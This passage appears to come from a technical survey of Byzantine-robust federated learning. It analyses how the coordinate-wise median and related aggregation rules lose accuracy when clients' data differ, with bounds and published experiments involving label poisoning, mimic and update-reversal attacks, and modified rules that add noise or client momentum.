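This $\kappa$ is a different number from the earlier one, and the value that Bolatov and colleagues give for the median grows with $\sqrt d$. That factor is avoidable too. The proof for the median above showed that its error in each coordinate is at most $2(n-f)/(n-2f)$ times the average honest distance in that coordinate. Collect these average distances into one vector. It is the average of the honest clients' vectors of absolute deviations, and an average of vectors is never longer than their average length. The median therefore satisfies the unsquared definition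 with

$$\kappa = \frac{2(n-f)}{n-2f},$$

which is 2.25 for 20 clients and two attackers, whatever the number of parameters.

The median's error still depends on the dimension, because $\kappa$ multiplies a variance that is summed over all $d$ coordinates. If a million coordinates each have a standard deviation of 0.01, the total variance is 100, and small errors can add up as in the earlier example of a million small shifts. The $\sqrt d$ penalty that Zhu and colleagues found for the median is therefore compatible with a $\kappa$ that doesn't contain $d$. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) note in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* that the definition of $\kappa$ hides this dependence, and that other methods achieve an error that doesn't grow with the dimension. One of them is filtering, whose error depends on the largest variance in any single direction, which could be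 as small as 0.0001 in this example.

### When differences grow with the gradient

All these floors assume that one number $G^2$ limits the differences between clients at every possible model. Even very simple losses can violate this. Suppose half the clients have the loss $x^2/2$ and half have $3x^2/2$. Their gradients are $x$ and $3x$, with variance $x^2$, which has no upper limit as $x$ moves away from 0. A wider model of heterogeneity lets the differences grow with the true gradient:

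$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert \nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta) - \nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

In the example the mean gradient is $2x$, so the condition holds with $G=0$ and $B^2=1/4$.

Under this model, an honest majority is no longer enough. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) proves that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

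$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

The limit is one half when $B=0$, but only one quarter when $B^2=2$. An example with 20 clients shows how a quarter can be enough. Ten clients have a flat loss and always send a gradient of zero. Five have the loss $(x-z)^2/2$ and five have $(x+z)^2/2$, and one of these two groups of five is Byzantine. The honest optimum is either $z$ or $-z$, but the server receives the same messages in both cases, and $z$ can be arbitrarily large. In both cases, the honest clients satisfy the condition with $G=0$ and $B^2=2$. The ten flat clients don't help the server choose between the two optima, so the attackers only have to match the other five honest clients in number. Something similar could happen with a parameter for a rare word, which receives a gradient only from the few clients that use the word.

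Below the limit, the unavoidable error grows as $f$ approaches it. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx restate the lower bound for strongly convex average losses as

$$\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta)\rVert^2 \ge \frac{G^2}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}.$$

With four attackers among 20 clients, this is $G^2/12$ if $B=0$ and $G^2/4$ if $B^2=2$. They also quote a worst-case upper limit on $B^2$ of $2(L/\mu-1)$, where $L$ and $\mu$ are the largest and smallest curvatures. If $L$ is ten times $\mu$, $B^2$ could be as high as 18, and 5% of clients could then defeat any method.

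A particular rule may fail earlier. The squared error of the aggregated gradient is now at most $\kappa G^2 + \kappa B^2\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_H\rVert^2$. If $\kappa B^2$ is 1 or more, the error can be as large as the gradient itself, and nothing guarantees that a step lowers the loss. Gaucher and colleagues therefore require $\kappa B^2 < 1$ for gradient descent, and under that condition the excess loss falls to at most

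$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{\mu\,(1-\kappa B^2)}.$$

With 20 clients and two attackers, the median has $\kappa^* = 1$ and so requires $B^2 < 1$, while a trimmed mean with $\hat f = 2$ requires only $B^2 < 8$.

The condition matters for the median even when nobody attacks. The median's $\kappa^*$ is then $9/11$, so $B^2$ must stay below $11/9$, and training can fail completely when $B^2$ equals $11/9$. Suppose 11 honest clients have a flat loss and the other nine have the loss $(x-z)^2/2$, which gives $G=0$ and $B^2=11/9$. The median gradient is zero everywhere, so the model never leaves its starting point, however far away $z$ is. The model does reach $z$ with the mean, or with a trimmed mean with a tolerance of two, which keeps seven of the nine nonzero gradients.

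## Experiments without attackers

In constructed cases, the median can stop training completely even when every client is honest. In experiments on standard image datasets without attackers, it has lowered accuracy by anywhere from zero to more than 20 percentage points, depending mostly on how unevenly the classes are distributed across clients.

### Digits sorted by class

Karimireddy and colleagues, in their paper on heterogeneous data, trained a small convolutional network on the MNIST digits with no attackers. They first made the classes unequal by giving each digit about half as many images as the one before it, so the most common digit had about 500 times as many as the rarest. They then sorted the images by digit and cut the list into equal parts, one per client, so most clients had images of only one digit. For comparison, they also divided the images among clients at random. In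 each of 4,500 rounds, every client sent one gradient computed on 32 images. The number of clients is 20 in the paper's main text and 24 in its appendix.

The table shows the average test accuracy over three runs, in per cent, with the variation between runs.

| Rule | Random split | Split by class |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.79 ± 0.10 | 98.75 ± 0.02 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 ± 0.22 | 80.36 ± 0.05 |
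| Geometric median | 98.62 ± 0.08 | 82.60 ± 0.84 |
| Krum | 97.95 ± 0.25 | 89.90 ± 4.75 |
| Centered clipping | 98.78 ± 0.10 | 98.78 ± 0.06 |

The median scored about 1 point lower than averaging on the random split and 18 points lower on the class split. Its three runs on the class split were almost identical, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the loss. The appendix lists both balanced and unbalanced classes for this experiment, so the two columns may differ in more than the split. Comparing rules within a column avoids that problem.

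The accuracy figure understates the damage because the test images had the same unequal class sizes as the training images. On this test, a model that recognised only the most common digit would score about 48%, one that recognised the two most common would score about 75%, and one that recognised the three most common would score about 88%. The median's 80.4% is between the last two figures, and Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the model had learned only the top two or three classes. On a test with equal numbers of every digit, such a model would score at most about 30%.

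The arithmetic of the last layer helps explain why the rare digits disappeared. With 24 clients, the commonest digit fills about 12 of them, the next about 7 and the third about 3, while the other seven digits share the remaining 3 or so. The network gives each digit $c$ a score, which includes a constant that training adjusts. Client $i$'s gradient for that constant is

$$\bar p_i(c) - s_i(c),$$

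where $\bar p_i(c)$ is the average probability that the model assigns to $c$ on the client's images, and $s_i(c)$ is the actual share of those images that show $c$. A client with no images of $c$ always sends a positive number. For every digit except the commonest, most clients have none, so the median is positive and each round lowers the constant, even if the model never recognises the digit. The mean gradient, by contrast, turns negative whenever the model predicts the digit too rarely overall. With the median, the model can still learn a second or third digit if the competing scores fall faster on that digit's images, but the few clients that hold a rare digit can't raise its constant.

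### The smaller loss on random splits

Even on the random split, the median had nearly twice the error rate of the mean, 2.3% compared with 1.2%. Small batches may account for much of the gap. An image that the model already classifies confidently produces almost no gradient, while a mistake produces a large one. At 97.9% accuracy, half of all batches of 32 images contain no mistake. Beyond roughly that point, most clients send gradients close to zero in any given round, and the rest have little effect on the median. The median run ended close to that point, at 97.7%. The match is probably partly a coincidence, since correctly classified images also produce some gradient, but the mechanism is the skewness bias that the theory predicts for clients with little data per gradient.

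The geometric median lost only 0.2 points on the same split. When noise is Gaussian and equally large in every direction, the geometric median's statistical efficiency approaches that of the mean as the number of parameters grows, because all the vectors are about equally far from the centre and so get almost equal weight. The coordinate-wise median's efficiency doesn't improve this way because it handles each parameter separately. But on the class split, the geometric median did almost as badly as the coordinate-wise median.

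Centered clipping lost no accuracy on either split. The rule returns the ordinary mean when every client's vector is within the clipping radius of the starting guess. The radius in these runs was 10, so this probably happened in most rounds. The result therefore shows only that a rule can avoid losing accuracy if it leaves honest vectors unchanged, not that every robust rule can handle class splits.

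### From the mean to the median in seven steps

The previous section gave some results from the CIFAR-10 experiments by Chen, Zhang and Huang. The full results show how accuracy falls as a trimmed mean approaches the median. The experiments trained ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters, on 16 clients with 3,125 images each. The next table gives the accuracy lost compared with plain averaging, in percentage points, when all clients are honest. Its second column gives the smallest no-attack error $\varepsilon$ that the theory allows at each tolerance.

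| Tolerance $\hat f$ | Lowest possible $\varepsilon$ | Loss at $\alpha=0.1$ | Loss at $\alpha=1$ | Loss at $\alpha=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 12.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 13.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 17.1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 18.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 20.3 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 7 (the median) | 0.78 | 22.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The median's loss is about six times larger at $\alpha=0.1$ than at $\alpha=1$. One reason is that any given class is nearly absent from most clients at $\alpha=0.1$, which is the condition that made the median lower the scores of rare digits on MNIST. The chance that a given class makes up less than 1% of a client's images is 62% at $\alpha=0.1$, 9% at $\alpha=1$ and practically zero at $\alpha=10$.

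The theory also predicts roughly this ratio between the losses. If clients differ only in their class mix, the expected squared distance between their gradients and the overall mean, at any given model, is proportional to $1/(10\alpha+1)$ for ten equally common classes. It is therefore 5.5 times larger at $\alpha=0.1$ than at $\alpha=1$. But going from $\alpha=1$ to $\alpha=10$ reduces the expected squared distance by a factor of nine, while the loss only falls from 3.8 to 2.4 points. Differences in class mix can't explain most of the remaining 2.4 points, which more likely come from random variation between clients' images and training steps. The median is less efficient than the mean at averaging out this variation.

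The worst-case bound correctly predicts that the loss grows with the tolerance, but not how it grows. The bound rises slowly at first and faster as the tolerance approaches half the clients, whereas in the runs with very uneven data ($\alpha=0.1$), a tolerance of only two already caused a loss of 12.6 points, more than half of the total. The way the data were split may explain this. On average, a given class makes up more than 30% of the images of only about two of the 16 clients, and those clients hold about three quarters of all the images of that class. Dropping the two largest and two smallest values can therefore remove most of what the server receives about a class. Raising the tolerance further mainly discards clients with much less to contribute on that class.

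Averaging also lost accuracy on uneven data, scoring about 15 points lower at $\alpha=0.1$ than at $\alpha=10$. Clients trained locally between rounds, so their models had drifted apart by the time the server combined them. The median's 22-point loss is in addition to the mean's. In the MNIST experiment, each client sent a single gradient per round, and averaging lost almost nothing on the class split. The average of equally weighted gradients is the gradient on all the data, whichever client holds which image, so the median's loss in that experiment came from the aggregation rule alone.

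The comparison across $\alpha$ isn't fully controlled because the training schedule also varied. Clients made one pass through their data per round for 800 rounds at $\alpha=0.1$, but two passes per round for 400 rounds at the other two settings. The total amount of local training was the same, but more frequent aggregation gives local models less time to drift. Within each column, all tolerances use the same schedule, so the schedule difference doesn't explain the drop from the mean to the median.

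Long local training doesn't fully explain the drawback of a high tolerance, since Yang and colleagues found the same drawback with a single gradient step per round, where local drift can't occur.

### When the median matches or beats averaging

A more recent comparison, *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies* (Makris, Dousis and colleagues, 2026), found less consistent results. It tested the median against plain averaging and five other methods on three image datasets. In the main experiments, ten honest clients all took part in each of 25 rounds, and the uneven split used $\alpha=0.5$. The study repeated the MNIST comparison with 20 clients and 50 rounds. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, and the figures for ten clients are means of three runs.

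| MNIST setting | Mean, even data | Median, even data | Mean, uneven data | Median, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clients, 25 rounds | 95.4 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 93.0 |
| 20 clients, 50 rounds | 94.9 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 94.8 |

With ten clients, the median lost 2.8 points on the uneven split and the mean only 0.2. This fits the pattern the theory suggests, though the effect is much smaller than in the class-split experiment. With 20 clients, the order reversed and the median was 1.6 points ahead. The larger setup therefore clearly changed how the median and the mean compared on uneven data, although Makris and colleagues conclude that it doesn't change the methods' relative performance. They don't report how much the results varied between runs, so a difference of about two points in either direction is weak evidence.

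The small effect is unsurprising at this setting. With a Dirichlet parameter of $\alpha=0.5$, the chance that a given class makes up less than 1% of a client's images is about 23%, compared with 62% at $\alpha=0.1$. A given class will therefore seldom be missing entirely from a majority of clients. An experiment at $\alpha=0.5$ can't rule out the large losses that occur on more extreme splits.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the median had the highest accuracy of the seven methods, with 80.9% on even data and 79.2% on uneven data. Makris and colleagues attribute this to its resistance to extreme or skewed updates. That explanation could hold even with honest clients, because the median is more efficient than the mean when updates have long tails. But we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the updates had long tails, and differences between clients don't easily explain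 the median's lead on even data.

On CIFAR-10, the median's accuracy fell from 39.3% on even data to 27.1% on uneven data. Averaging with momentum, in which the server carries over part of its previous update, fell from 41.6% to 32.3%. FedProx, a version of averaging that penalises local models for moving far from the shared one, fell from 43.3% to 32.6%. The median therefore lost 12.2 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for averaging with momentum and 10.7 for FedProx.

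These low figures are a reason for caution. Chen, Zhang and Huang reached about 80% on the same photographs with nearly even data, using a different network and much longer training. On MNIST, McMahan and colleagues reached 99% in 20 rounds of averaging in 2016. The 25-round runs probably ended well before training had settled, in which case they mainly measure how fast each method improves early on. The mean–median gap concerns where training eventually settles, and a method that settles at a worse point can still be ahead after a few rounds.

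Makris and colleagues also measured computing time. With ten clients on MNIST, the server took up to about twice as long to compute the median as the average, but each took less than 1% of the time clients spent training. At this scale, accuracy matters much more than sorting time.

### Splits, scale and step sizes

All three sets of published accuracies come from artificial splits that vary the class mix. Such splits are especially hard on the median because they can put nearly all the examples of a class in a few clients. Real clients may differ in other ways. For example, if each client held one person's handwriting, it could have examples of every digit in that person's style, so no class would be missing from most clients. The median might then lose less accuracy, but it might also ignore an uncommon way of writing a digit.

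Dang and colleagues recommend that studies report a direct measure of heterogeneity as well as the method used to split the data. They also list benchmarks with natural differences between clients, including the handwriting dataset FEMNIST and Shakespeare's plays. A direct measure is particularly useful when there are few clients, because two random splits with the same $\alpha$ can differ considerably. With 16 clients and $\alpha=0.1$, there is about a 12% chance that a given class won't make up more than 30% of any client's images. The median could affect that class very differently from one that dominates three or four clients.

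Average accuracy also doesn't show which clients lose accuracy. In the experiment with sorted digits, the model could have been excellent for clients with the most common digit and useless for clients with rare digits. Dang and colleagues recommend reporting differences between clients for this reason. Losing two points evenly across all clients would have very different consequences from completely losing a class that makes up 2% of the data.

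These experiments used 10 to 24 clients, so they don't test the median's weak case in the statistical theory, which is many thousands of clients with little data each. They also don't show how the median's disadvantage changes with model size. In other runs, which used the geometric median, Karimireddy and colleagues widened their network and found that $B^2$, the part of heterogeneity that grows with the true gradient, shrank. Larger models might therefore reduce the median's bias by fitting all the clients' data at once. But even their widest network was a scaled-up version of a small digit classifier, far smaller than a modern language model.

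Learning rates are another possible source of error. Karimireddy and colleagues used a fixed rate of 0.01 for every rule, and Makris and colleagues kept the default settings of their clients' optimiser. When honest gradients point in different directions, the median is often shorter than the mean, as in the earlier example where three clients each update a different parameter and the median is zero. With the same learning rate, training with the median takes smaller steps and may just need more rounds. A larger rate could make up for short steps, but it couldn't move the point where the median gradient is zero. Tuning the rate separately for each rule, and training until accuracy stops improving, would distinguish slow progress from lasting bias.

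## Experiments with attackers

When honest clients hold similar data, the median withstands attacks that make plain averaging fail. This protection weakens as their data become more different, because false updates are then harder to distinguish from honest ones. Against some attackers, plain averaging even produces a more accurate model than the median.

### Crude attacks

Obviously wrong updates are the easiest to resist. *Cost-TrustFL* (2025) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on 90 simulated clients, 30% of them malicious, with moderately uneven data ($\alpha=0.5$). It tested the trimmed mean rather than the median, but both rules discard extreme values coordinate by coordinate. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

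| What the malicious clients do | Mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Train on scrambled labels | 68.3 | 78.9 |
| Add random noise | 54.5 | 79.8 |
| Reverse their updates | 41.2 | 74.5 |
| Enlarge their updates | 32.8 | 71.2 |

Averaging lost between 21 and 56 points, and the trimmed mean between 10 and 19.

Chen, Zhang and Huang found similar results for the median on CIFAR-10. The random noise that ruined averaging lowered the median's accuracy by about four points on nearly even data. It caused no further loss on very uneven data, where using the median had already lowered accuracy.

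The median stops protecting the model when half the clients are attackers, as the theory predicts. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) made five of ten clients reverse their updates. On MNIST, accuracy with the median fell from 98.4% to 10.0%, and the mean collapsed in the same way. Krum still reached 97.5%, although it has no guarantee against so many attackers either. No rule can be safe against every attack by half the clients, but a crude attack may still fail against a particular rule.

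### How differing data weaken the median

Even a crude attack becomes harder to resist as honest gradients spread out. Suppose that 30% of a large group of clients reverse their gradients. In one coordinate, the honest values are normally distributed around the true gradient $g$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reversed values have the same distribution around $-g$. The mean is $0.7g - 0.3g = 0.4g$ for any $\sigma$, but the median depends on $\sigma$.

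| Spread of honest values | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = g/10$ | $0.40g$ | $0.94g$ |
| $\sigma = g$ | $0.40g$ | $0.51g$ |
| $\sigma = 10g$ | $0.40g$ | $0.40g$ |

The median removes nearly all of the attack's effect when honest values lie close together, but it does no better than the mean when they are widely scattered, because honest and reversed values then overlap almost completely.

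More careful attackers exploit the spread of honest values by pushing in the same harmful direction every round while staying within the honest range. With five Byzantine clients among 25, the rank bound allows them to shift the median by about 0.3 standard deviations of the honest values, so they can cancel any coordinate of the true gradient smaller than that. Larger batches reduce the part of the spread that comes from sampling noise, but not the part that comes from differing data, which matters most late in training, when the true gradient is small.

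Karimireddy and colleagues, in their paper on heterogeneous data, describe two well-known attacks of this type as much stronger when clients' data differ. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* (NeurIPS 2025) found that scaling these attacks to the variation among honest clients makes them significantly more effective, often more so than attacks designed for uneven data.

Real attackers might also combine methods. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) ran six kinds of attack at once in a system of 25 clients. Every rule it tested lost accuracy as the data became more uneven, and lost more when the number of Byzantine clients rose from six to 12, the largest possible minority.

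Such results don't separate the effect of attackers from the effect of uneven data. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), for example, tested the trimmed mean against clients with flipped labels on two CIFAR-10 splits. With 10% of clients malicious, accuracy was 73.1% on the less uneven split and 62.2% on the other. With 30% malicious, it was 67.4% and 53.0%. The gap between the splits grew from 11 to 14 percentage points, so most of it was already present with 10% malicious.

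### Copying an honest client

Karimireddy and colleagues designed an attack called mimic, in which all the Byzantine clients send the same update as one honest client. The server can't reject that update as implausible, because an honest client computed it.

They tested the attack on MNIST with equal class sizes, 25 clients and five attackers. In one version they divided the images at random. In the other they sorted the images by digit, so each of the 20 honest clients held essentially one digit. The table gives the accuracy after 600 rounds, in per cent, averaged over three runs, with the variation between runs.

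| Rule | Random split | Split by class |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93.20 ± 0.21 | 92.73 ± 0.32 |
| Centered clipping | 93.16 ± 0.22 | 91.53 ± 0.06 |
| Geometric median | 92.92 ± 0.25 | 78.93 ± 9.27 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80 ± 0.12 | 64.27 ± 3.70 |
| Krum | 90.36 ± 0.25 | 37.33 ± 6.78 |

On the random split, copying is almost harmless because every honest client sends roughly the same gradient. On the class split, copying changes the apparent mixture of digits. Each digit belongs to about two of the 20 honest clients, so five copies raise the copied digit's share of the average from 10% to 28% and lower each of the others to 8%. Averaging lost little accuracy because a model can still learn all ten digits from that mixture.

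Krum does worst because it favours vectors with close neighbours, and the copied client and its five imitators all send the same vector. Centered clipping probably behaves much like the mean here, as it does in the runs without attackers, so its result is little evidence that it would resist other attacks.

For the median, Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which every coordinate of every honest vector is +1 or −1 at random. If all 25 clients are honest, each agrees with the median in about 58% of coordinates. If five of the 25 instead copy one of the 20 honest clients, the copied client agrees in about 92%. The server then trains almost entirely on one client's data, although that client and its copies make up only six of the 25. With the mean, those six would have a combined weight of 24%.

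In the same example, most of the median's error is present even without the attackers' copies. Measured against the honest mean, the median's average squared error per coordinate is about 0.72 without attackers and 0.83 with them. The mean's error rises from 0 to 0.04.

This may also be true of the digit experiment. It includes no run without attackers on the same split, and the separate test without attackers used very unequal classes and 4,500 rounds. When 18 of 20 honest clients lack a given digit, the median tends to neglect that digit even without attackers. The 64% result shows how badly the median can do under this attack, but not how much of the loss the copying caused.

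Papers can use the same name for different attacks. Bolatov and colleagues also report results for "mimic", but their attackers behave honestly for a while and then push against the honest average. Their rules, including a median with an added mixing step, mostly kept about 90% accuracy or more on sorted digits, but this is little evidence of how well they would resist the copying attack.

### Mislabelled data

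A client can also do harm while following the protocol exactly. For example, users of an organisation's email system could mark spam as legitimate, and their devices would then compute correct gradients from wrong labels. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* and show that averaging can have a smaller guaranteed error than robust rules against such clients.

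Their analysis compares two distances from the honest mean gradient. The largest distance of any honest client's gradient is $\xi$, and the largest distance of any poisoned client's gradient is $A$. Unlike $G^2$, which bounds an average, $\xi$ depends on the most unusual honest client. Let $r$ be a robust rule's worst-case error divided by the largest honest distance. After long training, the bounds on the average squared gradient settle at levels proportional to

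$$\text{robust rule: } r^2\xi^2, \qquad\qquad \text{mean: } \left(\frac{f}{n}\right)^2 A^2,$$

with the same constant factor in both.

The average of all $n$ gradients differs from the honest mean by $f/n$ times the difference between the poisoned clients' average and the honest mean. That difference is at most $A$, which gives the term for the mean. A Byzantine client can make $A$ arbitrarily large, which makes the bound useless.

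Wrong labels have a limited effect. Peng and colleagues prove that in softmax regression, a basic classifier, an example's gradient is at most twice as long as its input, whatever its label. They also prove that, for non-negative inputs such as pixel values, $\xi$ reaches the same order as $A$ if each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has and the poisoned clients' inputs are of similar size. The mean's error is then of the best possible order for any method that can't identify the poisoned clients.

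No rule can guarantee an $r$ below the smaller of $f/(n-2f)$ and 1. With one poisoned client among ten, the lowest possible $r$ is 0.125, while the mean's factor $f/n$ is 0.1. With four, the lowest possible $r$ is 1 and the mean's factor is 0.4. If $A$ and $\xi$ are equal, the mean therefore has the smaller bound in both cases, and its advantage grows with the number of poisoned clients.

Peng and colleagues prove values of $r$ for the trimmed mean, centered clipping and FABA, which repeatedly discards the vector farthest from the average, but they do not analyse or test the median. Their theorem applies to any rule with a finite $r$, and the median's exact worst case from the theory above shows that it has one. For ten clients with one poisoned, $r^2$ is at most 0.8. The median's bound is then $0.8\,\xi^2$, compared with $0.01A^2$ for the mean, so the mean has the smaller bound unless $A$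 is about nine times $\xi$ or more. The median's bound may be too pessimistic, because $r$ allows for far worse vectors than mislabelled data can produce.

One of the ten clients in the experiments was poisoned. It replaced each digit label $y$ with $9-y$, either always or with a set probability. Besides the rules in the theory, Peng and colleagues tested LFighter, a defence that groups the clients' gradients and discards the group that looks poisoned. The table shows a small network's percentage accuracy on MNIST for several values of the Dirichlet parameter.

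| $\alpha$ | Labels flipped | Mean | Trimmed mean | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | 94.2 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | None | 94.1 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

On the most uneven split, the mean had the highest accuracy with or without flipped labels. In these runs it was not more resistant to the attack than the trimmed mean, since flipping labels lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points and the trimmed mean's by 7.5. The mean stayed ahead because its accuracy without the attack was much higher.

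At $\alpha=0.1$ with every label flipped, FABA and LFighter beat the mean by about 11 points. They sometimes did better when more labels were flipped. At $\alpha=0.05$, for example, FABA scored 85.7% with 60% of the labels flipped and 93.9% with 80%. A thoroughly mislabelled client is probably easier to identify, whereas the rule may keep a partly mislabelled one and discard an honest client with rare digits.

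The trimmed mean, the tested method most similar to the median, scored below the mean in all 36 combinations of split and flipping rate, though the differences were tiny on nearly even data. The median would probably have done no better on the uneven splits, since Chen, Zhang and Huang found that accuracy on such data falls as a trimmed mean approaches the median.

The ranking can reverse when data are evenly divided. Yin and colleagues found the median far more accurate than the mean when they used the same label change on randomly divided digits. Peng and colleagues also found averaging clearly worst for softmax regression on evenly divided data. Both results fit the theory, because $\xi$ is small when honest clients hold similar data, and a robust rule then adds little error.

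In the most extreme split, each of the ten clients holds a different one of the ten digits. The poisoned client therefore has the only training images of its digit, so the model can't learn that digit correctly under any aggregation rule. Averaging still performed best in this split, and generally did so with two or three poisoned clients as well. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) extends the finding to networks without a server, where robust rules may not consistently beat a weighted mean.

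*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) shows that label poisoning can still damage training with the median when attackers choose carefully which labels to change. In its tests on small networks, the loss of accuracy approached the loss caused by sending false gradients directly.

### Errors on new data

Peng and colleagues study how well training fits the honest clients' data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) instead compare Byzantine and poisoned clients by generalisation error, the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its expected loss on new data. A stable method has a small generalisation error, so they measure stability by how much the model's loss on any example can change if one honest data point changes and training runs again.

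For convex losses whose gradients are never longer than $C$, their upper bounds after $T$ rounds with step size $\gamma$ are

$$\text{Byzantine: } 2\gamma C^2T\left(\sqrt{\kappa}+\frac{1}{(n-f)m}\right), \qquad \text{poisoned: } 2\gamma C^2T\left(\frac{f}{n-f}+\frac{1}{(n-f)m}\right).$$

The last term in each bound is the ordinary effect of one data point among $(n-f)m$. The Byzantine bound covers robust rules in general. Boudou and colleagues define $\kappa$ by the variance in a single direction, but their proof also works with the total variance used for the median above, because the limit on gradient length bounds both. With 20 clients and two attackers, the median's $\sqrt{\kappa}$ is 1, compared with 0.11 for $f/(n-f)$, but the poisoning bound doesn't cover the median because it applies to rules that average $n-f$ gradients.

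To show that the difference is real and not just a weakness of the proof, Boudou and colleagues construct a problem for one such rule, SMEA. It averages the $n-f$ vectors whose largest spread in any direction is smallest. When at least a third of the clients are Byzantine, their attack causes a larger generalisation error than any data poisoning could, by a factor of order

$$\frac{n-f}{\sqrt{f(n-2f)}}.$$

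This expression is 2 when a third of the clients are Byzantine and about 3 when seven of 15 are. Byzantine clients have this advantage because they can watch the other clients' messages and change their behaviour when a single honest data point changes. Poisoned clients must choose their dataset before training and can send only gradients of the loss on those data.

In a simulation of the constructed problem with 15 clients, the Byzantine attack did more harm than the worst data poisoning for every number of attackers from one to seven. When fewer than a third of the clients are attackers, the proof doesn't show whether the gap between the two is more than a constant factor. The result also doesn't establish such a gap for the median, because the construction is specific to SMEA.

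### Matching the rule to the attacker

The server can use the ratio of $A$ to $\xi$ to choose between the median and the mean. If clients can send anything, $A$ has no limit and one client can ruin the mean, so the server needs a robust rule even if honest clients' data differ. The median is then a reasonable choice when the server can't bound the number of attackers, but the mimic experiment shows that its accuracy may still be poor.

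If the server can verify that clients compute their updates correctly, Byzantine clients can only poison their data. Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a client prove cryptographically that its update came from data it had committed to, without revealing the data. These proofs wouldn't detect wrong labels. Averaging could then be more accurate than the median when data differ greatly between clients. If their data are similar, the median would still be useful against mislabelling, because other honest clients would provide most of the information it discards.

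## Modified median rules: proofs and tests

The median loses accuracy when clients' data differ because only the few values in the middle decide each coordinate. Some modifications change the values before the server takes the median, while others use the median only to judge which clients to trust. Many recover much of the lost accuracy in tests, but most either weaken the protection against attackers or need an estimate of the number of attackers.

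### Added noise

Chen and colleagues have each client add random noise to its gradient before sending it. The noise must be symmetric around zero with a single peak, as Gaussian noise is, and $b$ is its standard deviation. For an odd number of fixed values $u_1,\dots,u_n$ with mean $\bar u$, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{median}(u_i + b\,\xi_i)\big] = \bar u + O\!\left(\frac{\max_{i,j}|u_i-u_j|^2}{b}\right), \qquad \text{variance} = O(b^2),$$

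where the $\xi_i$ are independent draws with variance 1. Without noise, only the rank of each value matters. With noise, a value far above the middle stays above it more often than a value slightly above it, so its size affects the result on average.

The table shows the effect of adding Gaussian noise to the three clients' best values from the earlier example, which are 1, 2 and 10 (mean 4.33).

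| Noise $b$ | Average median | Gap to the mean | Variance of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 2.13 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 0.58 | 14 |
| 10 | 4.16 | 0.17 | 48 |

Doubling the noise from 5 to 10 cuts the gap by more than a factor of three, which is a faster decrease than the $1/b$ rate that Chen and colleagues describe as a worst case. The variance also more than triples, but small steps average out the noise over many rounds. With $b=5$ and a step size of 0.01, the model would fluctuate around 3.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.27, whereas the plain median rule settles at 2.

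The added noise slows training. To reach a point where the true gradient is zero, the theorem uses noise that grows with the number of rounds $T$ and the number of parameters $d$, as $b = (Td)^{1/4}$. The bound on the average squared gradient then falls only as $d^{3/4}/T^{1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. With a million parameters and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives noise of about 316 in every coordinate, which would be far larger than most gradients. Chen and colleagues expect a fixed, moderate amount of noise to be enough for neural networks, partly because practitioners usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero.

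Chen and colleagues' MNIST tests used majority votes on signs, not the median itself. The first test had 100 images on each of five machines, and the second spread the full dataset over ten machines. In the second test, accuracy was very poor without noise and improved with it. But the noise was too weak to close the gap between median and mean, and they suggest that random exploration may account for part of the improvement. So the tests support adding noise more than they support the theorem's explanation of why it works.

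No test included attackers, who should benefit from the noise. If the honest values have a standard deviation of 1, adding noise with $b=10$ raises this to about 10, so the shift that five Byzantine clients among 25 can cause grows from about 0.3 to 3. Unlike the noise itself, this error doesn't average out. Chen and colleagues also expect such a trade-off. The best noise level therefore depends on the share of attackers, which the server doesn't know.

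### Client momentum

Momentum removes noise instead of adding it. Each client keeps a running average of its gradients and sends that average to the server:

$$v_i \leftarrow \beta\, v_i + (1-\beta)\, g_i .$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients and, while the model is nearly constant, has about one nineteenth of the sampling variance of a single gradient. If sampling noise causes most of the spread between honest clients, attackers who hide inside that spread can deviate only about a quarter as far as before.

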